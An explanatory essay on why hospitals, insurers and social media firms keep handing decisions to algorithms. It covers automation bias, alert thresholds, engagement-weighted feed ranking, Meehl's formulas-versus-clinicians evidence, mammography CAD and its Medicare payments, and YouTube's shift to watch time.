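# Why organisations keep delegating medical and content-recommendation decisions to algorithms despite documented harm

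## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn data into an output. Hospitals, insurers and social media companies use algorithms for decisions that people once made or that nobody could make at the same scale. Hospital software flags patients who are likely to be falling ill, insurance software helps decide whether the insurer pays for a treatment, and social media software picks the posts each user sees. Some of these systems have done harm, but organisations have mostly kept using them or replaced them with similar ones. They do so partly because of money and law, and partly because of how well people made the same decisions before.

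Delegation here means letting an algorithm's output settle a decision, either outright or as a default that people rarely change. Delegation is narrower than automation, which the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. A pump that delivers a drug at a set rate is automation but not delegation, because a nurse or doctor has already chosen the rate. Documented harm means harm shown by a study, an internal record, an official inquiry or a court finding. A study can estimate how often a harm occurs, while an internal record may show only that a company's staff believed it was occurring, and a court rules on the dispute before it.

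### Advice, default and automatic decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed each part to run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Delegation concerns the choice of action, and it has three degrees.

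The weakest form of delegation is advice, where a person decides and the algorithm's output is one thing to consider. For example, software may suggest how suspicious a mammogram looks while the radiologist gives the rating. Similarly, YouTube's sidebar suggests videos, and viewers can pick one or ignore them all.

When an algorithm's output is the default, it takes effect unless somebody intervenes. In a Utah pilot programme, software from the company Doctronic handles renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension and depression. Doctors review the output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription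 refill pilot program in Utah*. The 91% agreement could mean that the software is usually right, or that reviewers usually approve its recommendations without much scrutiny. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. On social media, the equivalent is the feed a user gets without asking for it, such as the algorithmically ranked "For You" timeline on X, formerly Twitter. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes this timeline as the default when a user opens the app.

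An automatic decision takes effect with no person reviewing it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It returns either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to screen again in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. No clinician has to read the image. X's software also makes automatic decisions when it filters posts. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) is a Russian-language account of code that X published that August. It describes safety labels that keep a post out of strangers' recommendations while the poster's followers can still see it, so the poster may notice only that new readers have stopped arriving.

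Other scales divide the range differently. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reserves its top level for software that runs a whole clinical workflow, from checking the image to scheduling the follow-up, and finds that no current system fully reaches that level. IDx-DR makes one decision within such a workflow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides the range by the human overseer's role. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

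An algorithm's advice can become the default without anyone planning it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice despite having information against it, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared.

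The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product did not exist, and few hospitals would knowingly buy one that erred on 12 images in 40, so the figures measure how far people can be misled rather than how often it happens at work.

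In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting those less. The paper contrasts this result with a study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement. It is therefore unclear how well requiring a professional to review every output protects against errors until someone measures how often reviewers catch them.

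### Risk scores and alerts

Many medical decisions delegated to algorithms rely on a risk score, an estimate of how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Someone has to choose a threshold for alerts, and the software flags only the patients who score above it.

Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the alert flags. At 80%, it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom the alert doesn't flag. At 90%, it leaves 855 of those 950 patients unflagged and flags the other 95. Staff therefore receive 135 alerts, of which 40, or about 30%, are correct. This percentage is the positive predictive value.

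Most of the alerts are wrong despite the high sensitivity and specificity, because healthy patients outnumber ill ones 19 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% of alerts would be right. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is misleading here. The alert in the first example classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly, while a rule that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly but miss every ill patient.

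Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alerts. With invented but plausible figures for the same 1,000 patients, one score might give these results:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill patients caught | Ill patients missed | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 98% | 30 | 20 | 19 | 61% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
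| Low | 90% | 80% | 45 | 5 | 190 | 19% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds five more ill patients and adds 95 false alerts, or 19 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In eye screening, a false alarm means an unnecessary specialist visit and a miss may mean lost sight, so it makes sense to favour sensitivity. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* found that EyeArt, another retina-reading system, tended to overestimate the severity of the disease, and attributes this to a design meant to avoid missed cases. On a hospital ward, false alerts distract the staff who have to respond to real ones, a persistent problem with alerts for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection.

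Developers often summarise a score by its AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUC is the chance that a random true case ranks above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ting and colleagues tested a retina-reading system on nearly 72,000 images and obtained an AUC of 0.936 for disease that needed referral, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. Given a random patient who needed referral and a random patient who did not, the system would score the first higher about 94 times in 100.

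An AUC measures only how well a score ranks patients. All three rows of the table could come from a single score with an AUC of about 0.9. A hospital that knows only the AUC cannot tell how many alerts its nurses will get or how many of those alerts will be right.

### How a feed scores a post

A ranking system, also called a recommender, orders posts or videos for each user by a predicted score. On most platforms the score is mainly a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the user will click, comment, share and so on, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) sets out:

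score = (weight of action 1 × chance of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × chance of action 2) + …

A model trained on past behaviour estimates the chances. The company's staff set the weights.

Suppose a feed scores posts by giving a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. For one user, a pleasant holiday photo has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. A provocative political post has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49 and goes first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. This order follows from the weight on comments and from what makes people comment, without anyone at the company having decided to promote provocation.

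These chances are larger than real ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. The lopsided weights are realistic, though. Facebook has also weighted comments far more heavily than likes. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply about 5 and a share by copied link about 20 (Hutchinson, 2026, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*). With X's weights for likes and replies, the holiday photo would score 0.10 and the political post 0.17.

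X also lowers a post's score for predicted bad reactions. Antipov lists weights of −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report to moderators. The report weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. X's developers added a note to correct some readers who thought one report cancels 468 likes. Even so, if the predicted chance of a report were 3 in 10,000 higher for the political post than for the photo, the political post would lose its lead.

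These weights change over time. By December 2026, a like counted for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows the code.

Clicks, comments, shares and time spent are known as engagement. Engagement is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that an algorithm is built to predict in place of what people care about. Companies choose it partly for a practical reason, which the Knight First Amendment Institute explains: a platform may want contented users who return for years, but no one can measure how much a single post contributes to that, while engagement with each post can be measured within moments. Another essay from the Institute gives a commercial reason, arguing that session length and engagement stand for the attention that companies sell to advertisers. But engagement can differ from what users want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction,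 and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for them.

Hospital records contain diagnosis codes, bills and test orders, so developers of medical algorithms train scores to predict these proxies for illness. A diagnosis code records what a doctor noticed and wrote down, which is not quite the same as whether the patient was ill.

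### Compared with what?

An algorithm's errors mean little until they are compared with how well people make the same decision without it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in its trial of 900 patients, so it missed about one case in eight. But even in rich countries, more than half of people with diabetes skip the recommended yearly eye examination, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. If those who attend are as likely to have the disease as those who don't, specialists who examined half of all patients and made no errors would find half of the cases. IDx-DR would find as many by screening 57% of patients. This would help only if the people it flagged then went to their specialist appointments, and many patients already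 skip eye examinations.

The baseline is harder to define for a feed, because no editor could order posts separately for hundreds of millions of users. The usual comparison is with a feed that shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

### Private gain and shared loss

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how an organisation can gain from delegating a decision when society as a whole loses. Let *g* be the organisation's gain per decision, in saved wages or extra revenue. Let *p* be the added chance of harm compared with a human decision, *L* the loss when harm occurs, and *s* the share of that loss that the organisation bears through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The organisation comes out ahead when

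*g* > *s* × *p* × *L*

and society comes out ahead only when

*g* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose an organisation gains $5 from each decision it hands to an algorithm, but each of those decisions adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm that causes a $200,000 loss, of which the organisation bears 10%. The expected loss per decision is $20. The organisation bears $2 of that and still comes out $3 ahead, while other people bear the remaining $18, so society as a whole is $15 worse off. Over a million decisions, the organisation gains $3 million and there are 100 extra harms, on average.

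Evidence of harm does not change this calculation by itself. Even if a study convinces everyone that *p* is 1 in 10,000, the organisation still gains $3 each time. In this example it would stop only if its share of the loss rose above 25%. Losses from a feed are even harder to charge to anyone, because no one can trace an injury to one ranking decision among billions. Contracts can make a company bear more of the loss. The maker of IDx-DR takes on liability for the software's readings in place of the clinicians, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

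The model counts the organisation's whole gain as a gain to society, which overstates the benefit if the money comes from a competitor or from patients whose insurer has refused them care. It also assumes that *p* is known, when *p* is usually what the two sides dispute. Counting the patients an algorithm missed is not enough to estimate *p*, because *p* is a difference and also depends on how many patients doctors would have missed.

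That difference can be negative. If the algorithm prevents one harm in every 10,000 decisions and saves $5 per decision, the organisation gains $7 per decision and society gains $25. But if the algorithm costs $5 more per decision than the people it replaces, society gains $15 and the organisation loses $3, because it recovers only $2 of the $20 in avoided loss. An organisation that bears little of the loss can therefore have reason to reject an algorithm that would do less harm than its staff.

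## 1954 to 2015: The evidence for formulas over judgement, and the first widely sold diagnostic software

Psychologists were comparing formulas with expert judgement decades before anyone sold diagnostic software. The earliest comparison dates from 1928, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each one, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted the facts that experts considered favourable. Prison psychiatrists made predictions about the same parolees.

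Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the results for two of the psychiatrists. When they expected a parolee to succeed, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they expected failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. If a parole board had followed the first psychiatrist, 70% of the people it kept in prison as bad risks would have succeeded on parole. The psychiatrists also skipped some doubtful cases, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

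### Meehl's comparison and the studies that followed

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the studies comparing clinical with statistical prediction in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinical prediction means a person weighs the facts in their head, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues. Statistical prediction means a formula or table combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strict one was, and in all but one the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate.

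Meehl was careful about how far these findings applied. Pollock quotes the book as saying that nearly all the studies predicted success in training or education, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Some researchers had tested their equation on the same people they used to fit it, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is. Researchers often hadn't recorded how skilled the clinicians were.

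In one of the fairer tests, Sarbin followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their grades from two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude test score, using an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Counsellors made their own predictions from those two numbers, further test results, an eight-page form about the student's background and an interview. The clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with men's grades and 0.70 with women's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for the counsellors' predictions were 0.35 and 0.69. Meehl treated the two methods as equally good in his 1954 book, whereas Grove and Meehl call the difference for men significant. On either reading, the counsellors' extra information did not visibly improve accuracy.

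The gap was much wider in a study by Wittman, who built a 30-item scale to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists for 52%. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so the scale did better than the psychiatrists partly by using their own observations.

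Grove later led a much larger count, summarised with Meehl in 1996 and published in full with four colleagues in 2000. The team looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour, and found 136. They counted one method as better only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By the 1996 count, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two methods tied in 64. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference to clinicians' accuracy.

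Formulas and experts tied in almost half of these studies, so the case for formulas also rests on cost. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. But a formula that someone sells can cost more than the expert, which makes the expert better value if the two are equally accurate. Grove and Meehl give the example of a computer service that charged about $30 a patient to interpret a personality test. Clinicians paid $30 an hour usually took 10 to 40 minutes to do the same work, which cost $5 to $20.

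### Why even a crude formula does well

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula could beat experts even if nobody had worked out the right weights for it. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' later ratings. A formula that put test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college on a common scale and added them up, with equal weights, reached 0.48. The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, but the same pattern appears in the larger studies that Dawes put beside it:

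| What was predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

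The second column of figures comes from formulas that researchers fitted to the judges' predictions, without using the real outcomes. Each formula still predicted those outcomes better than the judges did. The usual explanation was that a formula always gives the same fact the same weight, while a tired or distracted judge varies the weight from day to day.

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan then tried formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each weight, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. These did about as well as the formulas that imitated the judges, so the judges' particular weights added little beyond knowing which facts were good signs and which were bad.

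Weights matter so little because different sums of the same facts tend to rank people in similar ways. If two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights do better than equal ones when there are enough data to estimate them, which Dawes puts at 15 or 20 cases for each fact. The first row of the table drew on 861 patients and 11 test scores, and fitted weights did much better. The Illinois study had 90 students and 10 measures, and equal weights did slightly better.

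Experts were still essential for choosing the facts and recording them properly. Dawes cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors noted specific features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had noted did predict survival when a statistical formula combined them.

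The formulas were still not accurate in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for about 23% of the variation in the professors' ratings, and one of 0.19 for less than 4%. A university that switched to the formula would still have turned away many students who would have done well, and it could not have identified them without admitting them.

### The broken leg

Meehl's critics objected that a clinician can notice a rare but decisive fact that no formula includes. Meehl himself had supplied the standard example, in which an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If we then learn that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, it would be absurd to stick with 84%.

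Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. If a clinician and a formula each predict yes or no for 100 patients and agree about 80 of them, they must be equally accurate on those 80. In each of the other 20 cases, exactly one of them is right. A clinician who was right in more than 10 of those cases would be more accurate overall, but in study after study clinicians are not. Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians who overrule a formula tend to be wrong. This is a little too strong for the studies that ended in a tie, where the clinicians must have been right in about half of the disagreements.

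The example of the leg in a cast is so persuasive because anyone can verify the cast and everyone knows what it prevents. A psychiatrist who overrules a formula because a patient seems unusually determined to recover can't verify that determination as easily, or be as sure of its effect. People also remember the times when their hunch would have corrected the formula and forget the times when it would have spoiled a correct prediction.

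However, the argument doesn't show that every override is a mistake. Many disagreements arise because the clinician weighs ordinary facts inconsistently, and these could hide a smaller number of real broken legs, about which the clinician is usually right. Grove and Meehl accept this, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised letting clinicians overrule a formula only on very clear grounds.

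Meehl's book describes a study by Melton that suggests what happens without such a rule. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students, and when they saw the formula's predictions first, their own tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was of borderline significance. Seeing the formula's predictions did help the weakest counsellors, who then did as well as the best. An organisation that took this evidence seriously would delegate the decision to the formula and make overrides difficult.

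### Where the evidence stops

All these comparisons concern outcomes that somebody later recorded. Without such records, nobody can fit a formula or test whether it works. Dawes thought that even then, adding up a few sensible indicators would be better than intuition.

A formula can also lose accuracy when applied to new patients. Grove and Meehl thought this worry was usually exaggerated. If a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, it can lose 10% in a new clinic and still be ahead, though the advantage in the original studies was often much smaller than 20%. Grove and Meehl suggested that a clinic in doubt have a trainee or clerk tally the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases. The advice is sound, but it protects patients only in clinics that follow it.

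The choice of target is a harder problem, because a formula can be better than people at predicting the wrong thing. Dawes's formulas predicted grades, diagnoses and professors' opinions, which he admits are short-term and not very profound. He replies that nobody had produced a deeper outcome on which experts did better. That is a fair defence of formulas against experts predicting the same thing, but it doesn't show that the target is a good one, so it doesn't help a hospital or social media company that has picked a poor proxy.

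The studies only compared two ways of combining facts that people had usually already observed and written down. They did not test whether a machine could do the observing. Dawes thought experts were good at selecting and recording information but bad at putting it together. The software that spread through American breast screening after 1998 reversed the division of work this suggested, looking for signs of disease and leaving a human to decide what they added up to.

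### A second reader for mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software highlights suspicious regions on a mammogram so that the radiologist looks at them again, according to *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*. The radiologist still decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, so CAD is a form of advice. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998.

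About half of the cancers that mammography finds are visible in hindsight on an earlier image, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*. Having a second radiologist read the images raises sensitivity by 5% to 15%, and European screening programmes commonly use two readers. CAD offered a cheap substitute in the United States, where most practices could not afford or find a second reader, according to the radiologist Gromet in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*.

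*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested how the software's marks affected the decisions of 19 radiologists. They read 120 earlier mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, including 31 from women who went on to develop cancer before their next screening. The software made 340 marks, almost three per woman. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 and put at least one mark on 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%. They also recalled women without cancer in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%, and all 19 recalled more women than before.

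That trade looks less reasonable in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer. About a quarter of the women in this test had cancer, compared with around 5 in every 1,000 mammograms in practice. If the same shifts held in practice, 1,000 mammograms would produce about 70 extra recalls and half an extra cancer, or 140 recalls for each additional cancer found. This is only a rough guide, because the cancers in the test were unusually hard ones and the readers knew they were in an experiment. But at almost three marks per woman, a radiologist would see more than 500 marks for every cancer, and would have to dismiss nearly all of them while still acting on the one that marked the cancer.

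### What CAD did in ordinary clinics

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of CAD in everyday use, covering 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 sites in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven sites adopted CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare results at those sites before and after adoption, as well as between sites with and without CAD.

After the seven sites adopted CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician. False alarms therefore rose from 98 to 128 for every 1,000 women without cancer. Positive predictive value fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, so radiologists recalled about 31 women for each cancer, up from about 24. The biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Fenton said the extra biopsies were "not clearly associated with improved detection of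 invasive breast cancer", according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reports that Ferris Hall called the results surprising and disappointing in an accompanying editorial.

This documented harm is modest but real, since a false alarm means more tests, sometimes a needle biopsy, and a period of fear. The evidence is also observational and comes from only seven sites that adopted CAD, in its first years on the market, when radiologists were still getting used to it. Other studies found more favourable results. Gromet's group found in 2008 that CAD made a single reader more sensitive, with only a small rise in recalls. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. Both found nearly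 the same share of the cancers, but the single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women.

These results are compatible with Fenton's, because the trial and the US study used different human baselines. A screening programme that already paid two radiologists might save the cost of one by using CAD. An American clinic with one radiologist had no second salary to save, so it needed CAD to make that radiologist better.

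*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman, Buist and colleagues, 2015) answered that question with a larger and more recent sample. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 read without it. The mammograms came from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, and 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read them. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

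Radiologists using CAD found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, but not more cases of invasive cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. Ductal carcinoma in situ consists of abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which may or may not become dangerous. Among radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with it. One possible reason is automation bias. Some radiologists may have looked less carefully at areas the software left unmarked, but the study could not observe what they were thinking.

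These later data do not show the fall in specificity that Fenton's team measured. Better software, digital images or practice at ignoring false marks could each explain the difference. By 2015, the strongest complaint against CAD was that it cost money without improving accuracy. This applies to the CAD of that period, not to the newer AI systems that researchers have since tested in mammography trials.

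### Paying for each scan

CAD had spread widely long before Lehman's study appeared. By 2002, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, was paying extra for its use on mammograms. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of US mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, which attributes the rapid adoption to the approval and the payment. Only seven of Fenton's 43 sites had adopted it between 1998 and 2002. One figure is a share of scans and the other a share of sites, but the rise is too large to be explained by that difference.

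It is harder to say how much of the rise the payment caused, because approval had come only a few years earlier and clinics with one reader also had a medical reason to want help. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, observed that many researchers had studied CAD's accuracy but largely overlooked how clinics put it into practice. Still, clinics had a clear financial incentive to use CAD, since they received the extra fee whether or not it found anything. If CAD led to a false alarm, the woman went through the further tests and her insurer paid for most of them. Fenton's results, published in 2007, did not change these arrangements.

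By contrast, the formulas that Meehl and Dawes recommended were nearly free and had decades of evidence behind them, but hardly anyone adopted them. Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to select graduate students, and all four used it only to screen applicants before a committee took over. A Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor tried a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis that no clinician had been shown to beat, but dropped it because it made obvious errors. Clinicians made errors too, but theirs were harder to see. Meehl later added that psychologists who spent half their working time on tests and team meetings did not like to think that someone with less training could do the job better by using an equation. No insurer paid a supplement for using these formulas, and companies had little to gain from selling them.

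Lehman and colleagues concluded that insurers were paying more for CAD with no established benefit to women. Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) warned that CAD raised costs and might cause radiologists to miss cancers. The separate payment ended in 2017, when new US billing codes made CAD part of the price of a mammogram, so a clinic earned the same with or without it. In 2019, *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* reported that CAD was used in more than 70% of US screening examinations, but did not say which year the figure described. The new codes did not require clinics to stop using CAD, and a clinic that already owned the software probably had little to gain by switching it off.

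## 2009 to 2017: Social media feeds are handed to engagement prediction

Social media companies had an even stronger financial reason to delegate than the clinics that earned a fee for each CAD scan, because software that predicts what people will click or watch can increase the attention the companies sell to advertisers.

Platforms also had a practical reason to sort feeds by algorithm. Early feeds listed posts newest first, which needed no editor but favoured accounts that posted often. Someone who followed a newspaper that posted 40 times a day and a sister who posted once a week would get 280 newspaper posts for each one from the sister. In October 2009 Facebook made a feed sorted partly by likes and comments the default, and kept a newest-first version that users had to select. By 2013, according to the Facebook engineer Lars Backstrom, an average of 1,500 posts were available each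 time someone opened the feed, far too many for editors to sort for each user.

In 2016 Instagram, which Facebook owns, stopped showing posts in date order and began ranking them, saying that people missed 70% of their feeds on average. That July, Facebook (2016) told investors that ranking was already increasing the time people spent on Instagram and the amount they shared, though these increases do not show that users preferred the new feed.

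YouTube had a different problem, a catalogue that grew by hours of video every second. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) describes YouTube's 2010 system, which looked for pairs of videos that the same person had watched within about a day. If many people who watched one cookery video also watched another, the system could suggest the second to viewers of the first. Its suggestions accounted for 60% of the clicks on YouTube's home page.

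### What attention is worth

A feed's advertising income is the product of four numbers:

income = users × hours per user × adverts per hour × price per advert

In its accounts for 2016, Facebook reported 1.23 billion daily users in December and $26.9 billion in advertising revenue for the year, up 57% from 2015. It delivered 50% more adverts at a 5% higher average price, which accounts for the whole increase (1.50 × 1.05 = 1.575). The company attributed the growth partly to more users and more engagement, and partly to showing adverts more often.

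If people had spent 1% longer on Facebook that year and the other three numbers had stayed the same, the company would have earned another $269 million. That is about 16 cents per monthly user, but enough to pay more than 500 engineers $500,000 each. The gain would probably be smaller, because extra advertising space tends to lower ad prices. If prices fell by 0.5%, the gain would be about half as large.

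The sums have grown since then. Facebook's parent company, Meta, earned $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). On the same assumptions, 1% more time would have been worth about $630 million that quarter.

A company can also raise revenue without increasing the time people spend on its site. In 2015 Facebook delivered 38% fewer adverts than in 2014 but charged 140% more for each, partly because it had made some of them more prominent. In late 2017, shortly before it announced a larger change to its ranking, it began showing fewer viral videos. Facebook (2018) said that its changes had cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. Its advertising revenue in the last quarter of 2017 was still $12.8 billion, nearly twice the quarterly average for 2016, although the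 last quarter is always the strongest. A company can therefore choose to give up some of its users' time, which is easier when revenue is growing quickly.

### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to increase views, so a video with a misleading title or thumbnail benefited as soon as someone clicked. That September, YouTube explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) that it now favoured videos that kept people watching. It had changed its suggested videos in March and made the same change to search results in October, according to The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012).

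YouTube reasoned that people who watched more were happier with what they found. More viewing also meant more revenue for video creators. The company noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube plenty of room to grow. It reported that people clicked less and that total viewing time rose immediately.

Some invented figures show what the change fixed and what it didn't:

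| Video | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Average minutes watched per click | Minutes watched per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial clip with a misleading thumbnail | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Cookery lesson | 30 | 8 | 240 |
| Hour-long conspiracy film | 15 | 20 | 300 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading clip first, although most people leave it quickly. Ranking by watch time moves that clip to last place but puts the conspiracy film first, even though the fewest people chose it. Twenty minutes of watching counts the same whether the viewer learned something or came away believing something false. Watch time was a better proxy than clicks, but it created a new incentive to make videos that held people's attention for any reason.

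Critics inside and outside YouTube later complained that watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, according to Fortune (2019). These complaints do not show how often this happened. Researchers later tested the separate question of whether YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers.

The commercial results were much clearer. YouTube said watch time had grown 50% a year since the change, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, as more people bought smartphones and uploaded videos. By 2017, watch time had become the central measure for recommending videos at both YouTube and Facebook, according to *Beyond Views* (2017).

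### How YouTube's 2016 system chose videos

In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) explained how YouTube predicted watch time. The system used two neural networks, which are models that learn patterns by adjusting many internal weights. The first network cut millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, and the second ranked them.

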